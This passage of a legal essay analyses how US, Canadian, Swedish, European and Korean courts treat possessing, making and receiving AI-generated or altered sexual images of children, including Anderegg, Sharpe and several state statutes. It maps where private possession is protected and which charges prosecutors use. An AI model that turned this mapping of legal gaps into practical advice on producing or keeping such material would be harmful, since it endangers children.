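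The market argument is weak where developers collected abuse photographs by accident, because they created no demand for them. It is stronger where somebody seeks out CSAM to adapt a model. Even then, the government would have to connect the defendant's images to such a model, and in *Anderegg* it conceded that it could not link the images to any child. The judges said the record did not let them evaluate the issue. A prosecutor who wants to raise it will have to present evidence about a particular model at trial.

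### Whether to revisit the precedents

Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, want the Supreme Court to accept the invitation. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, Calvert (2026) argues that *Anderegg* shows the need for the justices to clarify the law on obscenity and CSAM. The exception he wants to modify is the protection that *Stanley* gives to possession at home. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argues that the justices who decided *Ashcroft* could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM on the present scale, and that this at least warrants another look at their reasons.

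These proposals would have different effects. If the Court overruled *Ashcroft*, Congress could again try to ban selling or keeping synthetic images that are not obscene, including serious films. If it overruled *Stanley*, the law on those images would not change, but states could punish adults for keeping obscene pictures of other adults. The narrowest change would be to leave both decisions standing and hold that *Stanley* does not cover obscene depictions of children. The government asked for something like this in *Anderegg*, and only the Supreme Court can clearly grant it.

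Lyons is right about scale, but less so about realism. The majority's answer to the market argument already assumed that synthetic images might be indistinguishable from real ones, and Thomas and O'Connor both discussed what would follow if they were. Scale helps the government's argument about enforcement, because it makes it harder to prove that an image is real and gives investigators more to sort. It does little for the claim that viewing leads to abuse, which depends on what viewers do and not on how many pictures exist. It may even weaken the market argument, because someone who can make as many images as he likes on his own computer has less need to buy them.

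Defenders of the precedents can say that the main reason for *Ashcroft* has not changed, because making an image with a better generator still doesn't involve photographing a child. FIRE, an American free speech group, also stresses how much the 1996 statute could have censored, and warns against fighting online exploitation at the expense of other liberties. The risk of censorship is a good reason to keep *Ashcroft*, but a weak reason to protect obscene images of children, because a work with serious value is not obscene.

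The better argument for not narrowing *Stanley* is the privacy of the home. Since 1969 the Court has protected what a person reads or watches there, even when it is worthless, and has made an exception for sexual material only to protect identifiable victims. An exception for imaginary children would have to rest on disgust at the possessor's tastes or a prediction about his behaviour, and the Court rejected both grounds when Georgia offered them. Calvert and Lyons would presumably answer that the risk to children warrants more caution than Georgia's general worries about public morals did. But that caution would equally justify seizing written stories about the abuse of children, which could have the same effect on the possessor.

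The Court would probably be more receptive to the argument about proof, since it concerns real victims and Justice Thomas, the only member of the *Ashcroft* Court still serving, has already described what would persuade him. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Court acknowledged how much the internet has changed since its early decisions about it, but also wrote that precedents do not lose their force simply because technology has changed. The Seventh Circuit quoted both remarks.

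Chat GPT Is Eating the World's blog post *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) called Supreme Court review of *Anderegg* likely. By early December 2026, no petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review had been publicly reported. The government's ordinary ninety-day deadline to seek Supreme Court review was November 23, though a justice can extend it by up to sixty days.

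Another case under section 1466A reached the Supreme Court first. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Court to review the conviction of their client, Eddie Seaton, over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer that showed no real or real-looking person. But the charge was possession with intent to distribute, so a ruling for Seaton would not necessarily settle whether the state may punish someone who keeps such an image only for himself.

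## What American law can still punish

*Anderegg* protects a person who keeps obscene synthetic images of children at home, but federal law punishes almost every way of getting them. Under section 1466A, the statute in that case, a first offender faces five to twenty years in prison for receiving an image, but no minimum sentence for possession alone.

### Receiving an image

Dwight Whorley was the first person convicted under section 1466A, according to the Justice Department (2005). In 2004 he used a public computer in a Virginia employment office to obtain twenty obscene cartoons of children while on probation for an earlier CSAM conviction. The jury also convicted him over fourteen photographs of real children and twenty obscene emails that contained only text. The judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

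Whorley argued that a right to possess obscene material at home must include a right to receive it. Judge Niemeyer rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, in *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2008). The Supreme Court had refused several times in the 1970s to extend *Stanley* to buying, importing or transporting obscene material, and Niemeyer saw no reason to treat a download differently. He also upheld the convictions over the cartoons, because the statute does not require that the child depicted be real and the provision at issue covers only obscene images.

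Whorley also objected that the word "receives" could apply to someone who opens an unexpected email or sees a pop-up advertisement. Niemeyer answered that the law punishes only knowing receipt, and that Whorley had searched for the material repeatedly. Niemeyer accepted that new technology might one day make it doubtful whether a person had received something at all, and image generators raise that doubt. Someone who uses a company's generator over the internet seems to receive the image from the company's computers, much as Whorley received his cartoons from a website, but someone who runs the software on a laptop at home receives nothing, because the image is made on that laptop.

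Judge Roger Gregory dissented in part in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Whorley*. According to Stanford CIS (2009), a centre for internet law, he thought the provision covered only depictions of actual children. He also asked whether prosecutors could have convicted Vladimir Nabokov for emailing excerpts from *Lolita*. The usual answer is that *Lolita* has serious literary value, though Nabokov would have needed a jury or an appeals court to agree. When the court refused to rehear the case in 2009, Gregory added that courts had not extended *Stanley* much beyond its facts.

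The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025) applied similar reasoning to three cartoons that officers found on Seaton's own computer. A jury had convicted him of receiving them. The judges held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the child is real or fictional. That is correct, but it would not have been enough to convict Stanley, whose films were also obscene. Seaton's lawyers did not cite *Stanley* in their petition to the Supreme Court. They argued that a rough cartoon cannot be obscene when no child was involved, which is a hard argument to win because none of *Miller*'s three conditions concerns a victim.

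Distribution is the easiest conduct to punish. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit partly upheld the judgment against Thomas Arthur, who ran a website with more than 25,000 erotic stories and faced charges over obscene images and other obscene material. The petition in *Seaton* cites the case for the rule that the child depicted need not exist.

### Keeping an image outside the home, and inside it

In 2017 a librarian in Kansas City, Missouri, discovered that someone had printed sexual drawings of a child, and traced the print job to David Buie's library card. Buie was under supervision after an earlier federal conviction. His probation officer searched his home with his consent and found the drawings on the kitchen table. Prosecutors charged him with possession under the same provision as Anderegg. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison.

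Buie kept an image on a kitchen table, which is very close to the facts of *Stanley*, but he argued only that the statute was vague and that it covered too much protected speech. In *United States of America v. David R. Buie*, Judge Shepherd (2019) rejected the second argument because a law limited to obscene material covers no protected speech. He did not mention *Stanley*, so *Buie* is weaker support for punishing possession at home than it first appears, and a defendant in the Eighth Circuit could still bring the challenge that Anderegg won. Prosecutors could probably avoid that challenge by charging someone like Buie with receipt.

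The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, did consider *Stanley*, two years before *Anderegg*. Matthew Ostrander was a homeless fugitive who camped in an outdoor stairwell in Gainesville, Florida. Marshals arrested him in a supermarket café, and investigators found 480 computer-generated images of children on his devices, none of which showed a real child. A jury convicted him of possession, and the judge sentenced him to fourteen years.

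Judge Marcus (2024), in *United States of America versus Matthew Lee Ostrander*, accepted that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps obscene images of imaginary minors in a private home. But he upheld the statute because Ostrander challenged it as a whole and had not shown that it punished a substantial amount of protected conduct. Marcus wrote that most defendants download or exchange hundreds of images, so he found it hard to imagine many who only possess them. That was a reasonable view of the cases he listed, which mostly involved downloads, but it fits less well now that a person can make hundreds of images without downloading any.

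*Ostrander* also shows how much the right depends on having a home. A man who kept the same files in a flat would have had a strong defence, while Ostrander, who carried everything he owned, had none. The rule follows from *Stanley*, which relied on both freedom of thought and the privacy of the home, but only privacy gives a reason to treat the two men differently.

Ostrander also argued that some of the images belonged to longer illustrated stories, so the jury, which saw only ten images, could not judge the work "as a whole" as *Miller* requires. That argument failed too, and it would be even harder to make for someone with a folder of separately generated pictures, because there may be no larger work for a jury to consider.

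### Making at home what one may keep there

The trial judge in *Anderegg* did not dismiss the production charge, so the government may try Anderegg for making images at home that it may not punish him for keeping there. The Seventh Circuit did not have to explain this difference, because the government had appealed only over the possession charge. Its opinion contains hints both for and against protecting production at home. The judges described the crux of the possession charge as Anderegg's actions in the privacy of the home, and he allegedly made the images on his own laptop. But when they listed the other charges, just after explaining that *Stanley* does not cover commerce, they grouped production with distribution and transfer.

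The distinction between making and possessing an obscene image can be defended. *Stanley* protected only "mere possession", and in 1973 the Supreme Court called the right "explicitly narrow and precisely delineated". Making an image also creates a new obscene picture that its maker can send to other people, as the government says Anderegg did. A legislature may reasonably prefer to prevent that picture from being made.

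The objection is that the reasons for *Stanley* apply at least as strongly to the maker of an image as to its possessor. If the state may not control a man's thoughts by forbidding him to watch a film alone, it is odd that it may forbid him to turn his thoughts into a picture nobody else will see. The government's four justifications in *Anderegg* are also no stronger against making an image than against keeping it. A possessor could share the picture as easily as its maker could.

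The right to possess images privately under *Stanley* gives almost no protection to anyone who uses a generator, because he has to make an image before he can keep it. A prosecutor who cannot charge him with possession can charge him with production, which carries a minimum sentence of five years. Someone who downloads images faces the same minimum for receiving them. *Stanley* therefore mainly protects people when prosecutors cannot prove they made or received the images, or when they did so too long ago to be charged.

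A court could make the law more consistent by extending *Stanley* to images that a person makes and keeps only for himself, while still letting the state punish production for others. *Ostrander* offers little support for this. Ostrander argued that the statute covered drawings an artist never meant to show anyone, and Marcus replied that obscene material has no protection beyond *Stanley*. He also thought there was no realistic danger that prosecutors would charge someone for an obscene doodle made in his bedroom. The danger is more realistic for generated images, as the production charge against Anderegg shows. If a jury convicts Anderegg of production, he can raise the question of extending *Stanley* on appeal.

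### Altered images of real children

The government's position is much stronger in case B. Federal law defines child pornography to include an image "created, adapted or modified to appear that an identifiable minor" is engaging in sexual conduct (section 2256(8)(C), quoted by Chief Judge Mordue in *United States v. Hotaling*, 2008). An identifiable minor is a real person whom others can recognise by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, and prosecutors do not have to prove the child's name. The image does not have to be obscene.

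The Supreme Court did not rule on this provision in *Ashcroft* and has not done so since. Federal appeals courts have upheld convictions under it, but they disagree on the reasoning.

The leading case about a man who only kept his images is *US v. Hotaling* (2011). John Hotaling, from New York, had combined the faces of girls he knew with the bodies of adults. According to JJIE, a news site on juvenile justice, there was no evidence that he had distributed the results. The Second Circuit held that such images are not protected speech, because the girls were recognisable and at risk of psychological harm from learning that an adult they trusted had used their pictures in this way. The judges thought it made no difference that the bodies belonged to adults.

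In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in a civil case. Dean Boland, a lawyer, testified as an expert for people accused of possessing CSAM. He altered stock photographs of two girls and showed the results in court to demonstrate how hard it was to tell real images from altered ones. The girls' families sued him and won $300,000. The appeals court held that the images harmed real children, and that Boland could have made his point with pictures of adults or of children who did not exist. That reasoning assumes that synthetic images are a lawful alternative, much as the Supreme Court assumed in *Ferber* that using young-looking adults was.

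The Fifth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), where a man's images showed his grandchildren. It placed the case between *Ferber* and *Ashcroft* because the images used real children but no child had engaged in sexual conduct. The judges upheld the conviction, reasoning that the Supreme Court's concern for children had always included their reputation and emotional well-being. But they rejected an increase in Mecham's sentence for sadistic material because no child had suffered physical pain.

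The Eighth Circuit took a more cautious route in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). Jeffrey Anderson had sent his eleven-year-old half-sister an altered image of herself. The judges doubted that the image belonged to the unprotected category in *Ferber*, since nobody had abused a child to make it. They applied strict scrutiny and held that the law passed because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the girl and no less restrictive way of doing so. The result was the same, but the reasoning depends on the harm in the particular case, so a possessor who has shown the image to nobody has an argument that he would not have in New York or Texas.

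### Two state courts that protected possession

New Hampshire's highest court accepted that argument in *State v. Zidel* (2008). Marshall Zidel, who had worked as a photographer at a summer camp, possessed images that combined the faces of girls from the camp with the bodies of adult women. The court reversed his convictions. It read *Ferber* and *Osborne* as concerned with the harm children suffer when someone abuses them to make an image or circulates the record of that abuse. Nobody had abused these girls and Zidel was charged only with possession, so the court concluded that the state had shown no harm to them. It left open whether the state could punish someone for distributing such images.

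In *People v. Gerber* (2011), a California appeals court reversed a father's conviction for possessing altered images of his teenage daughter. The decision rested mainly on the wording of the state's statute, which applied to pictures of a minor "personally engaging in or simulating" sexual conduct. The judges held that this required a real child to have actually done so. They interpreted the statute in light of the First Amendment, and thought altered images were closer to the synthetic images in *Ashcroft* than to photographs of abuse.

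The federal and state judges agree that sharing an altered image can harm the child, but they disagree about whether the image does any harm before anyone else has seen it. The reasoning in *Zidel* fits the original basis for *Osborne*, the connection between possession and abuse. The federal rulings rely more on the Supreme Court's remark about altered images in *Ashcroft*. That remark was not a holding and did not distinguish between keeping an image and sharing it.

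The facts favour the federal side, because other people saw the images in both cases even though neither man set out to publish anything. Zidel's came to light because he gave the camp's director discs of photographs that also contained them, and Mecham's when he took his computer to a repair technician. The control argument also supports the federal rulings, and it does not depend on a leak. But a court relying on it would have to say so openly, since the judges in Hotaling spoke mainly of the harm that would follow if the girls found out.

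The judges in these cases debated how much it mattered that the body belonged to an adult. That question matters less for generated images, which may contain no one's body. The federal rulings were based on the child's likeness, which a generated image can still show. A generated face that resembles a real child by chance may also count as an identifiable minor, even if the person who made the image has never heard of her. The knowledge requirement should protect that person, at least until somebody tells them about the resemblance.

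### Images "indistinguishable" from photographs

The PROTECT Act of 2003 also replaced the wording that the Supreme Court had struck down in *Ashcroft*. The federal definition of child pornography now includes a computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor engaging in sexual conduct, meaning that an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and an image need not be obscene to meet it. On its face, the provision covers realistic images in case A that *Ashcroft* seems to protect.

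Congress tried to avoid the conflict by letting defendants charged with possessing, receiving or distributing such an image avoid conviction if they prove that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. This defence does not apply to altered images. Hall and Carpenter quote the Senate committee, which called it "an absolute defense" and cited it as evidence that the bill respected *Ashcroft*. Unlike the 1996 statute's defence, the new one covers possession charges, and Justice Thomas had suggested that a more complete defence might save such a law.

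Whether the law can require a defendant to prove that an image shows no real child depends on who should bear the risk when nobody knows if the child is real. In 2002 the Supreme Court doubted that the government could make a speaker prove his speech lawful. That doubt still applies, because a man who downloaded his images usually cannot show where they came from and could go to prison for possessing protected speech.

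In 2003 the committee thought that realistic synthetic images were too expensive to make and would remain so for the foreseeable future, so nearly every realistic image would show a real child. On that assumption, the defence burdened very few innocent people. Hall and Carpenter point out that the assumption is now false, since almost anyone online can make such images cheaply. As synthetic images become more common, a presumption that the child is real will be wrong more often.

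The provision therefore cannot survive as a ban on synthetic images unless the Supreme Court departs from *Ashcroft*. It might survive as a rule about proof, which is how the committee presented it. The fairest such rule, which Congress did not write, would require prosecutors to prove that an image is not synthetic once the defendant had produced some evidence that it is. Prosecutors have largely avoided the issue, either by proving that the child is real or, as in *Anderegg*, by using section 1466A, which offers no such defence.

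The wording of the defence may cause another dispute. If a developer trained a generator on photographs of real abuse, prosecutors could argue that every image it makes was "produced using" actual minors. A court would probably resist applying this argument to everything the model can make, but might accept it where someone had adapted a model with photographs of a particular victim. Such an image would be close to case B anyway.

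### State laws on possession

Most states have passed laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM without waiting for the Supreme Court. Enough Abuse, a campaign against child sexual abuse whose list of state laws Judge Lee cited in *Anderegg*, counted forty-five such states in August 2025. The total includes laws on altered images as well as wholly synthetic ones, so it does not show how many states punish possession in case A.

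Texas passed one of the broadest state laws, Senate Bill 20, which took effect in September 2025. The law makes it a felony to knowingly possess, access with intent to view, or promote obscene visual material that appears to depict a child under eighteen, whether the image shows an actual child, is a cartoon, or was made with AI software.

Because the Texas law covers only obscene material, it avoids the main objection in *Ashcroft*. The obscenity requirement also makes the words "appears to" less of a problem than they were in 2002, because together they work much like the provision in *Whorley*, under which the child need not exist. The knowledge requirement excludes people who come across an image by accident.

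The Texas law makes no exception for possession at home, so on the reasoning in *Anderegg*, *Stanley* would bar the state from applying it to someone who merely keeps an obscene synthetic image there. The law's ban on accessing such images, which section 1466A lacks, has the same defect because *Stanley* also covers viewing. Including cartoons weakens the state's position further. Nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph, so Texas cannot defend that part of the law by arguing that it is hard to prove a child is real.

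Prosecutors have a way around these problems because Texas law defines "promote" to include manufacturing. A person who generates an image at home may therefore be guilty of promotion even if he never shows it to anyone. The production charge against Anderegg raises the same question.

A challenge to the whole Texas law would probably fail for the reasons in *Ostrander*, because the state can validly apply it to promotion and to possession outside the home. A person prosecuted for keeping images at home would have a better chance. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), a report from a Texas radio station, described *Anderegg* as a potential constitutional test for the state's law. But neither state nor federal courts in Texas have to follow the Seventh Circuit.

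California's Assembly Bill 1831, in force since January 2025, expanded the state's existing possession offence, at issue in *Gerber*, to cover digitally altered and AI-generated material that appears to show a person under eighteen. It punishes possession or control but has no access offence like Texas's, and the existing exemption for drawings still applies. The *Miller* conditions that the drafters added meet the objection in *Ashcroft*, but in case A they do not remove the conflict with *Stanley* that the *Reason* article pointed out.

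California's law is more secure in case B. The judges found that the old statute required a real child to have taken part, and the new wording removes that problem. They also doubted that the Constitution allows punishment for merely possessing an altered image. The new wording does not remove that doubt, but the doubt is hard to reconcile with the federal rulings, and *Gerber* did not have to settle it. If California requires altered images to be obscene, it demands more than the federal courts do.

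Some states do not require the image to be obscene. A Florida law of 2024 makes it a felony to knowingly possess or intentionally view a generated image of a fictitious person whom a reasonable viewer would take for a real child engaged in sexual conduct. This covers realistic images in case A that are not obscene, which *Ashcroft* protects both inside and outside the home. Of the three laws, it is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge, and unlike the federal ban on indistinguishable images, it has no defence for images made without a real child.

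No appeals court seems to have ruled yet on whether any of these three states may punish possession of a synthetic image at home. State prosecutors can often avoid the question because many defendants also have sexual photographs of real children and can be convicted for those alone.

### Image and conduct

The table summarizes American law as of December 2026. "Punishable" means that the Constitution, as courts have interpreted it so far, allows a conviction under an existing offence.

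| Image | Making | Receiving or sharing | Keeping at home | Viewing at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: synthetic image of a child, obscene | Punishable under section 1466A, though a court could still extend *Stanley* to private making | Punishable (*Whorley*, *Seaton*) | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*); the Eleventh Circuit agrees in principle (*Ostrander*); unsettled elsewhere | No access offence in section 1466A; the Texas offence probably conflicts with *Stanley* |
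| A: synthetic image of a child, not obscene | Protected (*Ashcroft*) | Protected, though a federal defendant may have to prove that a realistic image is synthetic | Protected, with the same problem of proof | Protected, with the same problem of proof |
| B: altered image of a real child | Punishable | Punishable (*Anderson*) | Punishable in federal court (*Hotaling*, *Mecham*); protected under *Zidel* in New Hampshire | Covered by the federal access offence, but the leading cases concern possession |
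| C: sexual deepfake of an adult | No general federal offence of private making | Publishing without consent is a federal crime | No federal offence | No federal offence |
| D: synthetic image of adults, obscene | Punishable if made for distribution | Punishable | Protected (*Stanley*) | Protected (*Stanley*) |
| D: synthetic image of adults, not obscene | Protected | Protected between adults | Protected | Protected |

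## Courts that weigh the offence against expression and private life

In Canada, whether a person may keep a synthetic sexual image of a child depends mostly on who made it. The rule comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Sharpe*, probably the fullest examination of possession offences under the proportionality test. The government conceded that its ban restricted free expression, so Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for six of the nine judges, had to decide only whether the restriction was justified.

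### Imaginary people

The Canadian offence covers any picture, "whether or not it was made by electronic or mechanical means", of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under eighteen and engaged in explicit sexual activity. McLachlin held that "person" includes someone who does not exist, because on the available evidence such material could do harm whether or not it showed a real child, and because in 2001 it could already be very difficult to tell a real person from a computer composite.

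She also held that an imaginary figure counts as under eighteen if a reasonable observer would see it that way, regardless of what the maker intended or the possessor believed. Canadian law thus covered case A long before anyone could generate such images on request. Childlight, a child-protection research institute, has urged Canada to amend its law to explicitly mention AI-generated images of fictitious children. That would make the law clearer, but *Sharpe* already covers most of what the amendment would.

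McLachlin read other parts of the offence narrowly. Kissing and hugging are not explicit sexual activity, and a photograph of a baby in the bath is not normally sexual. She held that the statute's defence of artistic merit protected anything that might reasonably be viewed as art, however crude, because it would be irrational to acquit good artists and convict bad ones. That was more generous than *Miller*, where the test is whether a work has serious value, though a possessor's own claim that his pictures were art was not enough. In 2005 Parliament replaced the defence with one that requires the accused's conduct to have a legitimate purpose related to art or a few other fields, such as science and education, and not to pose an undue risk of harm to people under eighteen.

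### A reasoned apprehension of harm

The trial judge in the British Columbia Supreme Court had looked for scientific proof that possession harms children and found little. The province's appeal court agreed with him by two votes to one. Justice Southin of that court went further and wrote that a ban on merely possessing expressive material "bears the hallmark of tyranny" and can never be justified.

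McLachlin rejected both positions. She held that the state can sometimes limit any right in the Canadian Charter, and that the trial judge had set the standard of proof too high. The state needs only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", meaning a fear based on some evidence, together with experience and common sense. The Court had applied the same standard to the general obscenity law in 1992.

The government offered five links between possession and abuse. McLachlin thought the evidence was clear on two, the use of images in grooming and the abuse of children to make them. She also accepted a third, that such material makes sex with children seem normal to the people who look at it, although "the scientific evidence is not strong". The fourth was that images incite abuse by feeding fantasies, but some studies suggested that they instead give some men a substitute. The trial judge had felt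 unable to say which effect was larger. McLachlin replied that disagreement among scientists does not defeat the government's argument, because human behaviour may not allow precise proof and courts cannot demand more proof from Parliament than the subject allows.

The last argument linking possession to harm was that possession charges lead the police to producers and distributors. The Criminal Lawyers' Association, an intervener, warned that this reasoning could justify many other violations of rights. McLachlin left the question open and called the help to the police a positive side effect. But she rejected the argument that laws against making and sharing the material were enough, because they do not cover private viewing or a private collection that its owner might use for grooming.

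She weighed these links for the offence as a whole and did not consider which of them still apply when the child is imaginary. The abuse of children in production, one of the two strongest links, does not. Case A therefore rests on grooming and the two claims about the viewer's mind, on which she admitted that the science was weak or divided.

Three judges would have upheld the ban without any exceptions. In their view, images that degrade children violate children's dignity and equality simply by existing, and the resulting harm to social attitudes can be inferred even though nobody can measure it. They thought it irrelevant who had made an image or how. These judges were willing to apply the group claim about dignity to possessors.

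### The two exceptions

Finally, McLachlin weighed the ban's benefits against its harm to expression. She found the benefits greater for all but two kinds of material. The first is anything that the accused alone wrote or drew and that the accused alone keeps, exclusively for personal use. The second is a recording of lawful sexual activity that the accused made or appears in, such as a teenage couple's pictures of themselves, if everyone involved consented and the recording stays private.

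Nobody exploits a child to make such things. A private drawing is also unlikely to change its maker's attitudes much, because the idea was already his. McLachlin weighed these small risks against the serious harm of a ban. People often work out what they think by writing or drawing it, so a ban on private musings "falls perilously close to criminalizing the mere articulation of thought". The Court read the exceptions into the law instead of striking it down.

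The exceptions cover making as well as possessing. Otherwise, as McLachlin pointed out, a person could lawfully keep a drawing and still be prosecuted for having drawn it. Anderegg may be in that position. The Canadian exceptions also apply outside the home, so a homeless man like Ostrander could rely on the first one for his own drawings. The accused must point to some facts supporting an exception, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Any intention to show the material to someone else ends the protection.

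Unlike the American right to keep obscene images at home, the exceptions do not protect someone who keeps a synthetic image that he downloaded.

### Whether a generated image is the user's own work

A person who types a request into an image generator and keeps the result to himself might seem to fit the first exception exactly, because he acted alone and no child took part. The software is not a second author in any ordinary sense, any more than a camera is.

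But McLachlin described the material protected by the exception as an expression of thought "created through the efforts of a single individual". Most of the effort behind a generated picture comes from the people who built the model and those whose pictures trained it. The software produces nearly everything visible from the user's idea. The user is in some ways more like someone who commissions a drawing, and a commissioned drawing falls outside the exception because two people made it.

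The reasons behind the exception also apply only in part to AI-generated imagery. The worry about punishing thought applies to a written request about as well as to a diary entry, since both put a fantasy into words. It applies less well to the resulting picture, which may contain much that the user never imagined. This unimagined content also weakens McLachlin's point that a person's own creation cannot do much to change his attitudes, especially if he asks for hundreds of pictures and keeps the ones that surprise him. A realistic image would also be more useful than a sketch to an abuser who got hold of it.

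Where the generator runs may also matter. If the user generates the picture through a company's service, the company may keep a copy, and then he is not the only one who holds it. This problem does not arise if he runs the generator on his own computer.

I think a court could reasonably allow or refuse the exception for a crude or cartoonish image, but would probably refuse it for a realistic one. Canada's Supreme Court has been reluctant to widen the exceptions. Sealy-Harrington and Menuz write on a Canadian law blog that Alberta's appeal court widened the exception for private recordings in 2013, and that the Supreme Court later restored the original version.

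Altered images should be an easier case. The reasons for the exception do not extend to case B, although the exception's wording might seem to cover a man who alters a child's photograph and shows nobody. McLachlin was writing about "works of the imagination", and for recordings of real people she required the consent of everyone shown, which a child in an altered image has not given.

### Canadian judges and AI images

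The first Canadian prosecution over AI-altered images of children seems to have been *R. c. Larouche* (2023), in the Cour du Québec. Steven Larouche pleaded guilty to possessing some 545,000 files of CSAM, making some of them available, and producing about 86,000 files with deepfake software. He had altered existing material, so the images were of real children. There was no evidence that he had shared the deepfakes or intended to.

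The prosecution wanted six years for the production offence alone, to deter others from using the technology. Larouche's lawyer asked for twenty months, arguing that nobody had abused a child again to make the files. Judge Benoit Gagnon accepted this argument, but held that the children's image and the sexual integrity tied to it had been violated again. He also repeated the market argument from *Sharpe*, that new files feed a demand for novelty, although these files had apparently never reached a market.

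Gagnon nevertheless refused to impose an exceptional sentence because of the technology, since a judge may not punish one man disproportionately to deter others. He sentenced Larouche to a total of eight years, with 42 months for production, 54 months for possession and a concurrent term for making files available. He did not discuss the private-use exception. Larouche had pleaded guilty, and if the reasoning above is right, the exception would not have helped him.

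The Alberta Court of Justice's *R v Hijazi* (2025) is closer to case A. Police found 4,088 images and four videos on Abdul-Rahman Hijazi's devices. Most of the pictures of sexual acts were drawings or computer-generated, while the photographs of real children mostly showed them posing. The files dated from 2018 to 2023, so few can have come from today's generators. The exception for one's own work did not apply because Hijazi had downloaded the files. He pleaded guilty to possession.

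The prosecution asked for eighteen months in prison. Justice Stirling instead imposed two years less a day to be served in the community, with strict house arrest. According to NCPAC's case summary, *R v Hijazi*, the judge called possessing computer-generated images grave but less harmful than possessing material made by abusing real children, and thought it therefore deserved a lower sentence.

Ontario's appeal court drew the same distinction in 2026, according to an extract in the Revue de droit criminel, a legal blog. It held in *R. v. Elias* that a judge sentencing a possessor must consider whether the collection shows real children. Elias's collection did, which made his offence more serious.

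Judges can act on the distinction only if they have some discretion over the sentence. In *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Senneville* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada gave judges nationwide that discretion by striking down the one-year minimum prison sentence for possessing or accessing CSAM. It held, by five votes to four, that the minimum was cruel and unusual punishment. The majority considered a hypothetical eighteen-year-old whose friend sends him an intimate picture of the friend's seventeen-year-old girlfriend, which he looks at briefly and keeps on his phone. The majority thought a year in prison would be grossly disproportionate for him, while the dissenters objected that this example had little to do with the two men before the Court. In July 2026 Quebec's appeal court also struck down the one-year minimum for distribution, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *Mandatory minimum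 for child sex abuse material is unconstitutional, says Quebec court*.

In 2025 Canada's Supreme Court called the production of deepfakes "a present and growing danger for children worldwide", according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026). But there is no Canadian decision about a person who generated wholly synthetic images, kept them to himself and pleaded not guilty. One may come soon, as Global News' *Calgary man accused of possessing thousands of A.I. child pornography images* reports that the use of AI to sexualize images or create CSAM has led to several charges in Alberta over the past year and a half.

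The Canadian offence covers only images of people under eighteen. In 2025, an Ontario judge ruled that a man accused of sharing a fake nude picture of his wife had committed no crime, because the offence that protects adults did not cover fakes, according to CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife* (2025).

### A Swedish translator's drawings

Sweden's Supreme Court used a similar test in *B 990-11* (2012) to acquit an expert on Japanese culture who had lived in Japan and translated manga. He had a large manga collection on his computer. A trial court had convicted him of possessing 51 illegal drawings, and an appeal court had reduced the number to 39.

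The judges agreed that the 39 drawings were pornographic and showed recognisably human children, but the figures in 38 of them were obviously imaginary. The legislature had given several reasons for punishing possession, including the possibility that children were abused to make the images, the risk that someone would use them to entice children, and the insult to children in general. The judges thought these reasons were all much weaker for unrealistic drawings. They also gave weight to manga's place in Japanese culture. Punishing possession of the 38 drawings would go further than necessary, so they interpreted the offence as not covering them.

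The judges said the offence undoubtedly covered the last drawing, which was realistic. They still acquitted him, because Swedish law excuses possession that is justifiable in the circumstances, and they found that one such picture among a translator's many drawings was justifiable.

The judgment protects cartoons better than *Sharpe* does, but it gives no help to someone who keeps realistic synthetic images. Sweden also has its own exemption for private work, and its terms look worse for users of generators than the Canadian ones. As the judgment describes it, the exemption covers drawings that a person has made by his own hand and does not intend to make available to others. (European Union law has a private-use exemption too.)

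### Strasbourg and Seoul

The European Court of Human Rights first considered the subject in *Karttunen v. Finland* (2011) (Ó Fathaigh, 2011). Ulla Karttunen, a Finnish artist, had downloaded hundreds of sexual photographs of teenage girls and very young women from free websites. She exhibited them in a Helsinki gallery to show how easily anyone could find them. A Finnish court convicted her of possessing and distributing the pictures, but accepted her good intentions and imposed no penalty beyond confiscation.

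The Strasbourg judges agreed that her conviction interfered with her freedom of expression even though she received no penalty. They unanimously held that the interference was justified to protect morals and the rights of the people in the photographs, and declared her complaint inadmissible as plainly unfounded.

*Karttunen* is weak authority for punishing possession in case A. The pictures were photographs of real people, whose privacy was one of the Finnish courts' main concerns. Karttunen had also displayed them publicly and complained only about freedom of expression, so the European court did not have to consider her right to respect for private life. The decision does show how little the European court will interfere. It accepted morals as a legitimate aim, and it gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", which is some freedom to decide what their own society needs.

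South Korea's Constitutional Court voted five to four in June 2015 to uphold a law that punishes sexual depictions of characters recognisable as minors, including animated ones. The majority reasoned that repeated exposure to such material could distort people's attitudes and lead to crimes against real children. The dissenters objected that nobody had clearly established this connection. The cases concerned people who had shown or distributed the material, so the ruling supports a possession offence only indirectly.

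### Why these courts accept weaker proof

The American and Canadian courts considered much the same claims within fifteen months of each other. In *Ashcroft*, the American court rejected them because, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, it found the link between virtual images and actual abuse "contingent and indirect". The Canadian court accepted them in *Sharpe* on evidence that was hardly stronger.

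The constitutional texts partly explain the difference. The Canadian Charter expressly allows reasonable limits that are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". Article 10 of the European Convention lists the purposes for which a state may restrict expression, including the protection of morals. The First Amendment contains no such list, so American judges treat some categories of speech as unprotected and apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on the rest.

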